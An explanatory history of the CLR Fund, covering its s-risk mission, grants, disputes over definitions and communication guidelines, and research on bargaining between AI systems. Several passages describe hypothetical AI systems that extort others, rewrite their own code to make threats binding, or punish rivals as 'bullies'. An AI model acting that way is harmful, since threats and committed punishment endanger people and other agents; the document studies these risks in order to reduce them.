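# The CLR Fund (formerly the EAF Fund): grants to reduce suffering risks from advanced AI

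## What the fund is for and how it began in 2018

The CLR Fund is a small fund through which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, makes grants for research and study meant to reduce suffering risks from advanced AI. By late 2026 it had made 46 grants, totalling about $1.39 million, £191,000 and €2,500. Three fund managers decide by simple majority. Under the rules on CLR's *CLR Fund* page, individuals, charities and universities can receive money, but CLR itself cannot because of the conflict of interest.

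The fund began in November 2018 under CLR's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). EAF was part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

### Suffering risks and conflict between AI systems

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Most scenarios involve a civilisation, human or artificial, that spreads through space and creates far more minds than have ever lived. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by whether the suffering would be a side effect of a large project, harm that a powerful agent intends, or the result of natural processes.

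The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, describes two ways, among possible others, that AI could bring about such a future. An AI indifferent to suffering might build worker machines or run vast simulations that contain minds in pain, if doing so helped its goals even slightly. Or, in a conflict between a compassionate faction and one without compassion, the second might threaten to create suffering unless the first gave way. The threat would work because the first faction cares about suffering.

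Althaus and Gloor admit that any one scenario is speculative, but they argue that only one of many has to come true, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. This argument is weaker for side effects than it looks because, as they concede in a note, an indifferent AI could also create happy minds by accident. Threats are different because whoever makes a threat picks the outcome that the other side dreads most. When a reader asked at the end of 2018 what set EAF's research apart from that of other groups, the reply was that the difference in practice was its focus on conflict involving AI systems.

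Part of this research concerns acausal interaction, in which agents take account of each other's choices without any contact. Suppose two copies of a program run in separate rooms with no way to communicate, and each must either cooperate with the other or betray it. Each knows that the other runs the same code and will reach the same answer, so each has a reason to cooperate, because its copy will then cooperate too. Whether that is a good reason depends on the agent's decision theory, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and goals into a choice. An agent that considers only what its choice physically causes will betray its copy.

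### Why EAF wanted a fund

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had offices in Basel and later Berlin, and did much of its fundraising in the poker industry. In its plans for 2018, EAF reported that its project Raising for Effective Giving (REG) had collected about €3 million there since 2014, mostly from a few large gifts by high-stakes players. Further growth in poker looked unlikely, and attempts to use the same model in e-sports, fantasy sports and finance had failed. About a third of the 2018 budget went to EAF's research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, which looked for ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. EAF expected some of the institute's researchers to leave during 2018 and continue their work at universities.

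That last expectation did not fit the way the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had been raising money. Poker players and other donors had been giving to charities, many of them well known. In its plans for 2019, EAF listed among its mistakes that it had been too slow to act on the insight that its fundraising was "ill-suited" to individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations, which it had come to think were the most valuable things to finance. A pooled fund avoids this problem because donors pay into one pot and the managers find the recipients. EAF said it did not know how many good funding opportunities existed outside its own organisation. It planned to hire a researcher for grantmaking and then see how many there were.

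### The terms of the launch

Stefan Torges of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) announced the fund on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 November 2018. The fund had $68,638 at the time. EAF expected to have between $400,000 and $1.5 million to allocate in the first year and to make grants at least every six months. A matching campaign, which still used the fund's earlier name, REG Fund, doubled donations until 29 December.

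EAF put four priorities in its first tier. The first was decision theory, because EAF thought that in a world with several powerful AI systems, the outcome may depend partly on how those systems reason about one another, and that conflict between them could do great harm. The second was AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, together with "fail-safe" designs. EAF reasoned that some failures are much worse than others, so it is worth working on what happens when alignment fails.

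Its example of a fail-safe was the surrogate goal. For instance, the owner of an AI negotiator could train it to care about a worthless token as much as about the owner's money. If the training works, an extortionist can do just as well by threatening the token, and nobody loses anything that matters if he carries out the threat.

The other two first-tier priorities were broader. Macrostrategy research examines which large-scale developments matter most for the long-term future, and EAF hoped it would reveal considerations that changed its priorities. EAF prioritized AI governance because the norms and rules around AI development will shape what gets built, and cautious, cooperative norms among researchers might prevent bad outcomes. EAF placed the theory and history of conflict in the second tier, for lessons that might apply to AI. The second tier also included "moral circle expansion",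 the effort to win moral consideration for all sentient beings, which EAF described as a fairly broad way to influence the future.

One forum reader pointed out that little in this list is specific to s-risks. Jonas Vollmer, one of the three managers, agreed. He replied that he was most interested in s-risk questions within those areas, but expected the research to help in other ways too, such as by making mutually beneficial trade between AI systems more likely.

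Vollmer was EAF's co-executive director. The other managers were Lukas Gloor, who was responsible for prioritisation at EAF, and Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics and suffering who had helped to found the Foundational Research Institute and still advised it. Any two of them could approve a grant. The managers would consult experts on particular points, but EAF held that no senior academic could judge a proposal by its expected effect on s-risks, because academic research on the subject barely existed. That was a fair description of the field in 2018, but it meant the fund had no outside check on its judgement of how grants would affect s-risks. EAF said openly that donors should give only if they trusted the managers or EAF itself.

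### What counts as a worst case

The announcement first described the fund's mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks) from artificial intelligence". A reader objected in the forum thread that EAF's own explanation of s-risks included any event leading to a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. That future would have ten billion happy lives for each unhappy one, and the reader thought it would be "a pretty amazing outcome". The reader asked whether the managers considered human extinction benign by comparison.

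The disagreement depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. If happy and unhappy lives are equally intense, only someone whose rate is above ten billion to one would rather that future did not exist. Such people are rare, but some think no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering.

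Gloor accepted the complaint about wording. He wrote that EAF was already thinking of narrowing the term to cover only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering. He said the managers disagreed about extinction. At least one held the view that worried the reader, while Vollmer would find the mixed future vastly better. Gloor promised that this would not affect grants, because the fund wanted to avoid anything that was slightly good on one plausible moral view and very bad on another.

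He then argued that if a mostly happy future contained a group suffering from a specific problem, nearly everyone could support solving that problem, but very few would support preventing the whole future to do so. Gloor conceded that the available interventions are crude, and that he could sometimes justify shifting probability from s-risks towards extinction. He would reserve this for futures that almost anyone would call terrible, or those that contain most of the suffering, and he doubted that the reader's example was among them. The promise therefore depended more on the managers' restraint in choosing projects than on any agreement about values.

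EAF changed the mission to reducing "the worst s-risks from advanced artificial intelligence". By August 2019, Althaus and Gloor's essay had also changed its definition of s-risks to "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" is relative to the expected future suffering that people can influence. The essay kept its example of 10^25 unhappy beings but did not show that this number is large by the new measure.

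After CLR posted the new definition in the launch thread, another commenter pointed out that, on one reading, it excludes an event that is 99.9999999% certain and would cause a tremendous amount of suffering. The expected total already includes nearly all of that suffering, so when the event happens, the expectation rises by only about a billionth of the amount at stake.

The commenter suggested comparing the world with the event to the world without it, or comparing the event's suffering with what other causes are likely to bring. Both changes deal with the near-certain case. But under any relative measure, an event could stop being an s-risk because of new evidence about an unrelated danger. Suppose one event would cause 10 units of suffering, and the expected total from everything else is 1 unit. The event is significant by comparison. If new evidence about another danger raised that total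 to 500, the event might no longer count as an s-risk, even though it would be as likely and as bad as before. The commenter allowed that this might be acceptable from some perspectives. It may be acceptable for a funder, who has to rank dangers against each other anyway, but it is strange in a definition of a kind of event.

CLR has still kept the wording, which also appears at the top of the published notes to *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk that predates the revision. On its *Research* page, CLR describes its goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI, returning to the phrase that started the argument but without the parenthetical that equated it with s-risks.

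The fund's name caused a smaller dispute. One reader complained that "EAF Fund" told outsiders nothing and proposed something like "suffering reduction fund". EAF replied that it had considered "S-risk Fund" but thought that name would make it harder to raise money from people new to these ideas, such as poker professionals. The reader worried that donors who did not understand a fund's aim might be giving for social reasons. EAF answered that it always told donors the fund was about reducing suffering in the long-term future, and it did not rule out changing the name. The fund became the CLR Fund in 2020, when EAF's s-risk work took the name Center on Long-Term Risk.

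### The first two grants

The fund had already made two grants by the time of the announcement. The first, of $26,000, went to the research group Rethink Priorities on 18 September 2018. It was mainly for a survey of what effective altruists believe about population ethics, which concerns how to value futures with different numbers of people and different amounts of happiness and suffering. The Foundational Research Institute had put the same question on its own list for that year. EAF reasoned that if members of the movement knew each other's values, they would find it easier to compromise, and some might change their priorities after open discussion. It also thought nobody else was likely to pay for the survey. A smaller part of the money was for a representative survey of attitudes to reducing wild animal suffering, which David Moss of Rethink Priorities would lead with academics at Cornell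 University.

CLR's grant list gives these reasons but no results. Moss later published on the second subject. In *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* (2025), Sleegers, Moss and colleagues tested a 16-statement questionnaire in four studies with 2,866 participants. In one study of 830 people in Britain, which Rethink Priorities summarised in Faunalytics' *Understanding People’s Attitudes Towards Wild Animal Welfare*, 90% agreed that they care about wild animals in pain whatever the cause. Support for intervening in nature averaged 4.32 on a seven-point scale, just above neutral. People who thought wild animals live pleasant lives were, if anything, slightly more concerned about them, contrary to what many advocates assume.

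EAF had wanted this kind of information, but it is uncertain whether the 2018 money contributed to it. The later team aimed to build a measuring instrument.

The second grant, of $27,450 on 27 November 2018, went to Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It funded a teaching buy-out, which releases an academic from teaching, and was meant to double his research hours for a year. He planned a dissertation on AI and decision theory, in collaboration with Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, that would examine acausal trade, meaning bargains between agents who never communicate. EAF wanted to know whether such interactions between AI systems are possible and what they would mean for effective altruists' priorities. According to a short biography by Kokotajlo, he left the doctorate for the research group AI Impacts, then worked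 at CLR and at OpenAI, and now heads the AI Futures Project.

The surviving work from the grant period is a forum post from August 2019, *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019). It considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will also give in to credible threats. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

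In this argument, whether an agent commits "first" depends on whether it has learned of the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on which commitment came earlier in time. An agent might learn of the other's commitment by prediction alone. Acausal bargaining makes the race worse because others may already be reasoning about an agent's thoughts and acting on them, so the agent feels pressure to commit before it has thought for long.

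Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fair division. To illustrate, suppose two such systems must split ten units of a resource, and the second can use at most five. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product of gains, which is five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 6⅔ and the second 3⅓. If the first system follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, their demands add up to 11⅔, and each is committed to punishing the other as a bully.

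Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that people rarely make ruinous threats. He replied that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. The argument is informal and doesn't use a model, and he presented it as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". By September 2020 he had added that he considered the problem one of the most important things to think about. The main question is whether systems clever enough to enter such a race would also be clever enough to recognize the danger and avoid it. An April 2025 post that links to *The Commitment Races problem* is titled "Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. CLR evidently still takes the problem seriously, since its April 2026 research agenda on bargaining between AI systems also links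 to Kokotajlo's post.

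## The first open application round, 2019 to 2020

The managers first invited the public to apply in the summer of 2019. They offered about $800,000 and set a deadline of 12 August (EAF Fund, 2019). Applicants could ask for money to build capacity, for instance through scholarships, self-study or workshops, or to support research, for instance by paying for a teaching buy-out, computing power or conference travel. The managers said they cared more about talent and depth than about a larger community, and they expected the round to suit mainly people who already knew EAF's work.

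Most of the research topics in the call concerned threats and bargaining. The managers wanted work on surrogate goals, on games between programs that can read each other's code, and on how people behave when they deal with advanced AI. They also asked how new technology might make threats, or refusals to give in, more credible, and suggested the game theory of ransomware as a model. The call also listed acausal trade, theories of rational choice for agents with limited computing power, and AI policy. On AI policy, the managers advised most applicants against focusing on s-risks because the field was still too young.

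### How a surrogate goal would work

The call described surrogate goals as promising but not well studied. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who faces extortion by Bob, decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across.

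An example helps show what this would achieve. Suppose Bob threatens to burn down Alice's house unless she pays him 10 units of money. The house is worth 100 to her, and burning it would cost him 2. There is a 60% chance that she pays, and if she doesn't, he carries out the threat. Bob's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. Alice's expected loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46, of which 40 comes from the chance that the house burns.

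Now Alice changes her goals so that she minds the sphere as much as losing the house. She still pays 60% of the time when threatened. If making the sphere costs Bob 1.9, slightly less than arson, his expected gain from threatening it is 5.24, so he threatens that instead of arson. By Alice's original goals, her expected loss falls from 46 to 6. Bob still extorts as much money as before, but when Alice refuses, he only makes a sphere.

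This works only if Bob's incentives stay almost the same. If the sphere cost him 5 to make, he could expect to gain only 4 from threatening it, so he would go back to threatening the house. He would also go back if Alice took the sphere less seriously and paid only 30% of the time, because his expected gain would drop to 1.67. Baumann adds that a threatener who loses from such a change may punish whoever made it to discourage others, and that the punishment would harm the original goal.

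An error in Bob's favour causes a different problem. If the sphere cost nothing to make, his expected gain would rise to 6. An extortionist who must spend 5.5 to find a victim would not make a threat for a gain of 5.2, but would for a gain of 6. Baumann therefore wants the change to be "threatener-neutral".

Baumann (2019) points out in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* that this is hard to achieve when neither side knows much about the other. In the example, some extortionists may be able to burn a house at a cost of 1 instead of 2. They would expect 5.6 from threatening the house, so the sphere that costs 1.9 would not deflect them. Alice could choose a surrogate cheap enough to deflect everyone, but this would make extortion more profitable for the others.

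Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. After the change, Alice has a reason to keep it secret, since nobody can threaten a sphere they have not heard about. Baumann thinks convincing a threatener may be easier for AI systems, because the threatener could run a faithful simulation of its target, or developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had independently thought of a similar scheme, objected that the idea is unstable because an agent that really cares about the sphere has the same reason to protect it with yet another surrogate. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, although he admitted it is unclear how to build in such a commitment.

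### What the fund paid for

None of the grants that followed funded work on surrogate goals. In its review of the year, the Effective Altruism Foundation reported six grants totaling $221,306.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed | $81,503 | A year free of teaching for research on decision theory |
| Tobias Pulver | $63,456 | A master's degree, as a step into AI governance |
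| Wild Animal Initiative | $39,200 | Research on wild-animal welfare and the long-term future |
| Modeling Cooperation team | $20,000 | Models of races to build powerful technology |
| Jaime Sevilla | $12,147 | A model of when actions are time-sensitive |
| Riley Harris | $5,000 | Summer schools and conferences abroad |

Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge, had already defended evidential decision theory in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In a review of the book, Weirich (2015) describes the dispute as being about whether a rational choice aims for good effects or for good news. The two aims usually lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem.

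In that problem, a player faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the player would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted the player would take both.

Evidential decision theory evaluates each option by the payoff the player should expect if he learns that he has chosen it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who takes only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and taking both adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there.

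Two copies of a program that must choose without contact are in much the same position as the player, and evidential reasoning favours cooperation between them. The managers thought that understanding such reasoning better could eventually lead to more cooperative outcomes when advanced AI systems compete. But they had also noted in the call that agents who reason this way may face new dangers, including s-risks.

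In its grant list, the Center on Long-Term Risk says the managers were unsure whether Ahmed's work would ever apply to AI safety. They funded it partly because academic philosophers had not yet accepted non-causal theories, and partly to gain experience with academic grants.

Ahmed published two articles on evidential decision theory in the journal *Mind* in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. The managers had also expected a book. *Evidential Decision Theory* (Ahmed, 2021), a short introduction from Cambridge University Press, argues that people make better decisions by considering what their choices reveal instead of what they cause. The book's subject and date fit the plan, but CLR's entry for the grant does not mention it. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, a primer posted on the forum LessWrong, draws on Ahmed's book and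 the work of Richard Jeffrey, who introduced the theory in 1965.

### A proposal that divided its reviewers

Miles Tidmarsh, Vasily Kuznetsov, Paolo Bova and Jonas Emanuel Müller asked for $75,000 to study how cooperation might defuse a race to build AI. They wanted to extend an existing model, *Racing to the Precipice*, by simulating many individual agents. The managers consulted advisors inside and outside the organisation, many of whom liked the general direction and thought the team competent. One advisor, who looked at the project in more detail, was tentatively negative and thought the team might need more research experience. Another doubted that agent-based models were yet useful for understanding AI races, and wanted a closer connection to real-world problems.

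The managers observed that the team often asked for outside comments but made less productive use of criticism than other grantees. They counted Müller's long commitment to effective altruism and his awareness of accidental harm in the team's favour. They granted $20,000, called it mainly an investment in the team's learning, and encouraged the applicants to consider other lines of research. Some managers thought this pessimism might be mistaken, and that the experience could be worth the money even if the team ignored the advice.

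The group, which works as Modeling Cooperation, kept the race model. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analyzed it with equations instead of agent-based simulation. In the original model, each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety, and more safety slows it down. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. "Enmity" measures how bad it is for a firm to lose to a rival, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 give a 25% chance of avoiding disaster.

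Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose they pledge half to causes they value at 80% of a win for themselves. Losing then matters less because the winner keeps less, and effective enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44 under the formula Bova and colleagues derive. The chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45%. On a scale where a safe win without the clause is worth 1, the winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 and each loser's from 0.05 to about 0.23.

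Bova and colleagues found that firms have the most to gain from such a clause when the competition is most dangerous. They assume that every firm joins and that the winner honours its promise, but acknowledge that a firm with profits this large might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

It is uncertain how much the fund's $20,000 contributed to this work, which appeared about 20 months after the first payment. In August 2022, Bova and colleagues announced a web app for exploring another model of AI competition, which Modeling Cooperation built with the political scientist Robert Trager. A team that includes Tanja Rüegg, who helped announce the app, later sought funding on Manifund in an appeal titled *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance*. The team said its work beyond the near term would be uncertain if the campaign fell short.

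### Investments in people

The managers also had doubts about the two smallest grants. Sevilla wanted to work out when an action is urgent and to refine the argument that preventing extinction keeps future options open. The managers thought this foundational research would probably not produce significant new insights, and that applying standard models to his scenarios was not a priority for reducing s-risks. They might have rejected his application if they had not been impressed by a draft paper he was co-writing on quantum computing and AI alignment. They hoped he would occasionally contribute to the fund's priorities. Sevilla later co-founded Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

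Harris was a master's student at the University of Adelaide considering a doctorate in economics. One manager was unsure whether Harris could catch up quickly with s-risk research, produce outstanding original work and explain his thinking clearly. The grant was a fairly cheap way for Harris to find out whether an academic career suited him.

Pulver's grant raised a conflict of interest because he had worked for EAF. It mostly covered living costs in Zurich while he studied international relations and technology policy at ETH. Two of the three managers had worked with him and were highly confident in their assessment, and the third also supported the grant. The managers said they had considered the conflict carefully. They argued that grants within their own network were particularly cost-effective, and said they were also spending time getting to know other potential grantees.

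This argument has some merit, since former colleagues know things about an applicant that an application form doesn't show. But the same familiarity can bias their judgement, and the fund's rules did little to guard against that. The two managers who knew Pulver had enough votes to approve the grant by themselves, and if both had stepped aside, the remaining manager could not have approved it alone. Pulver received 29% of the money the fund awarded in 2019, and another $1,941 for survey work in 2021.

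Another former staff member, Kaj Sotala, received $50,083 in January 2020. He was studying what multi-agent models of mind imply for cooperation and the nature of suffering. These models treat a mind as a collection of interacting parts. The managers considered this work only indirectly relevant to s-risks but said they wanted to support Sotala's research in general, partly because he had co-written an influential paper on superintelligence and astronomical suffering.

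CLR said a grant suited Sotala better than a job because his research was distinct from its own priorities. This explains why CLR did not employ him, but it is a weak reason for the fund to pay him, since the fund serves much the same priorities. The case for the grant therefore depended on his record. In 2020, Sotala added to his series of posts on LessWrong. The managers had particularly valued his plans for academic publications, but CLR's review of that year mentions only the posts.

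### Wild animals

Two grants funded work on wild animals, which the managers did not consider a main priority for the fund. The Wild Animal Initiative, which had absorbed a project that EAF once housed, planned to study how lasting and reversible different ways of helping wild animals would be. The managers liked the organisation but did not evaluate it thoroughly. They thought it had not yet developed its ideas about the long-term future well and was too optimistic in some of its hopes for the project. They funded it because the research might increase concern for preventing suffering, and partly because the fund had so much money available. In 2020 the organisation published a post on designing wild-animal interventions for the long term.

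In August 2020, the fund gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics, a charity that wanted to establish research on wild animal suffering in universities and among animal advocates. The managers tentatively believed that careful work on the subject could have a lasting effect on people's moral outlook, by teaching them to recognise a problem even when it is inconvenient and hard to solve. They had also noticed that several active members of the s-risk community had built an activist identity around wild animals.

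The managers were uncertain whether they wanted this kind of activism to grow. A careless advocate might conclude, for example, that destroying rainforests is good because fewer animals would live and suffer there. They trusted Animal Ethics to avoid such harm, but said that before any second grant they would investigate whether funding this work was "robustly valuable". Neither organisation appears again in the fund's list.

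### Why $600,000 stayed unspent

In mid-December 2019 the fund still held $600,000. EAF attributed this partly to not having filled the post of research analyst for grantmaking. It had made two job offers that year, one for this post and one for an operations analyst. One candidate declined, and the other appointment failed within a few months. In hindsight, EAF thought it should perhaps have hired more slowly and understood the roles better first.

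Because of the surplus, EAF recommended that people interested in the fund give to EAF itself, as the fund could use only a limited amount of additional money. More grants followed in 2020, but the balance was still $576,879 at the end of November. By then CLR had found general application rounds "not to be very valuable so far", and it planned to look for suitable recipients itself.

### Open Philanthropy and the communication guidelines

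EAF also gained a large donor. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist work, recommended a two-year, $1 million grant for some of EAF's research and general operations. EAF said the money would also support grantmaking. Good Ventures, a partner foundation of Open Philanthropy, dates the award to July 2019.

Open Philanthropy said it had felt "ambivalent about EAF's work to date". It shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought such speculative work could be counterproductive if people communicated it carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise goals that people with different values share.

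Around the same time, two sets of writing guidelines circulated privately. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried about readers who combine three beliefs: that the future will contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value by one's own standards whatever others think, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. Such a person might try to cause human extinction.

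Vollmer and colleagues therefore recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how bad the future could be overall. They advised authors who did discuss it to include some of the best opposing arguments. If honesty and cooperation conflicted, they recommended choosing honesty.

Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, wrote the companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). He asked authors to acknowledge that the future might contain terrible suffering even if humanity survives, and to state any assumptions that people focused on suffering might reject, such as the view that future lives will be good on average.

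A commenter on EAF's review thought this arrangement was uneven. The commenter argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so mentioning it is easy for them, while EAF was asking people focused on suffering to present arguments against their own moral views. Vollmer replied that both documents contained similar requests, and that balanced writing would also persuade more people.

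Knutsson (2019), a philosopher who had worked for EAF's research institute, made the more serious accusation that the guidelines suppressed pessimistic views in ethics, and asked whether the grant had partly served to buy silence. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also understood that the guidelines were binding on everyone EAF employed or funded, although the September 2019 text only "encourages" people to follow them.

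Knutsson asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its grant page. Knutsson also published his exchange with Stefan Torges of EAF, who said he could not share further information and later said EAF did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue.

Most replies in the forum thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* were critical of Knutsson. One commenter thought it reasonable to discourage people from trying to end the world, and faulted him for not giving those he accused a chance to respond. But EAF's own review supports part of his account. EAF wrote there that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. This makes some connection likely, but does not establish that the guidelines were a condition of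 the grant.

EAF published both documents in December 2019 and conceded that it should have published them sooner and should have asked for feedback more systematically. CLR planned to evaluate their effects at the end of 2020, then postponed the evaluation by a few months.

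## The turn to cooperation between AI systems, 2020 to 2021

EAF renamed its work on s-risks the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020. CLR (2020) explained that the old name of its research arm, the Foundational Research Institute, had seemed "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group. The staff had also moved to London, and British law restricts the word "institute". CLR left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism. EAF remained the legal body that paid the grants.

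The fund's priorities also changed. In 2018, EAF had put the theory of conflict in the second tier. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) made that theory the centre of a research agenda. Jesse Clifton, CLR's new research director, wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, or between people who use such systems against each other.

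### Why capable agents might fail to agree

Fighting usually destroys something that both sides could have shared, so clever agents should find a settlement that each prefers to a fight. Clifton starts with three reasons why they might not, which the political scientist James Fearon put forward in 1995 to explain wars between rational states. The thing in dispute may be impossible to divide. One side may be unable to trust the other to keep an agreement. Or each side may have private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it.

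Clifton thinks the first reason is the weakest. Suppose two countries claim a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If they fight, the first can expect 40 and the second 20. If they both trust a simulator of the war, they can run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner, which raises those expected values to 60 and 40. But the loser must accept the result, and both must first agree on the odds, so the other two problems remain.

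Private information can prevent a deal even when war is wasteful for everyone. Suppose two countries could fight over a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time and an equal one 50% of the time, so it expects to win 70% of wars. If war costs each side 10, a strong country will refuse any settlement worth less than 60. A weak country can pretend to be strong, so a settlement that always keeps the peace has to offer both sides 60, which is more than the prize can cover. If war cost each side 20 or more, an even split would satisfy everyone. Clifton cites a general result of this kind by Fey and Ramsay, that a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough.

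Advanced AI could ease these problems or make them worse. Systems that can inspect each other's code might verify claims and promises that people have to take on trust. But a system that can rewrite itself to force itself to carry out a threat can make its threats more believable, and more powerful parties can do more damage when talks fail. Even complete honesty would not help the two systems in Kokotajlo's example, which commit to different standards of fair division. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR said a major theme of its year was that AI developers might reduce such risks by coordinating on certain features of their systems.

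### Why game theory and machine learning

CLR planned to build a research field around bargaining between AI systems that learn, using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses rewards to train several AI agents in an environment where each agent's result depends on what the others do.

Game theory describes what rational agents would do, but trained systems may behave differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers even though they lose money. Clifton points out that rejecting such an offer is equivalent to carrying out a costly threat, and that some ways of training AI agents together could give them similar habits. Experiments with learning agents can check for this. CLR also hoped to make machine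 learning researchers more aware of the obstacles to cooperation, and was building its own collection of test environments because those in the literature did not capture the problems it cared about.

After the disappointing open rounds, CLR wanted to investigate particular fields and then look for people to fund. In 2020 it briefly investigated three fields: moral circle expansion, people or AI systems that want to cause suffering, and machine learning and bargaining. It was pursuing grants only in the last field, where it wanted to publish its own research first as an example for potential grantees.

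### The Michigan grant

The largest grant on the fund's list fits that plan best. In October 2021, the fund paid $251,060 to the University of Michigan for a two-year project under Michael Wellman, a professor of computer science who leads its Strategic Reasoning Group. The money covered some of his time, a graduate student, part of a senior research scientist's time, travel and computing. Wellman was to extend a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis and apply it to the design of bargaining agents.

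The method is for games that are too complicated to solve on paper but possible to simulate. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) describes it as a loop. The analyst chooses a few strategies for each player, simulates every combination many times, and averages the results to fill in a small table of estimated payoffs. A computer can solve this table for an equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another strategy in the table. A learning algorithm then plays the full game against opponents who follow that equilibrium and searches for a strategy that does better. The analyst adds the new strategy to the table, simulates the missing combinations, and solves the table again.

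For example, suppose two negotiators have 10 units to split, and the analyst starts with two strategies. A negotiator using "Soft" asks for half but gives way to a tougher demand, while one using "Firm" demands 7 and never accepts less. The learning algorithm will later find a third strategy, "Probe", in which the negotiator opens with a high demand and backs down if the other side holds out. The table shows what a negotiator using the strategy on the left earns on average.

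| | Against Soft | Against Firm | Against Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Firm | 7 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Probe | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

With only Soft and Firm available, one equilibrium has each negotiator playing Firm half the time. Against such an opponent, Soft earns (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and Firm earns (7 + 1)/2 = 4, but Probe earns (6.5 + 2.5)/2 = 4.5. The 0.5 a player could gain by switching to Probe is the "regret" of the old solution. Once the analyst adds Probe, the new equilibrium is to play Firm about 57% of the time, Probe 43%, and Soft never. Each negotiator now earns only 3.36.

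Both negotiators end up worse off, even though the algorithm added a strategy only when it improved the result for whoever used it. The method predicts what self-interested negotiators will do. Getting them to cooperate still requires changing the agents or the rules of the negotiation.

The managers thought publications might draw machine learning researchers' attention to bargaining problems, and that other researchers might use the training environments and algorithms the project produced. They also had evidence that Wellman took the risks of advanced AI seriously, such as his affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They disagreed about "the ultimate merit of this line of research" but concluded that it was a bet worth taking. CLR did not publish the arguments on either side. Clifton's agenda contains one possible objection, that a better technical understanding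 of credible commitments might make threats more effective.

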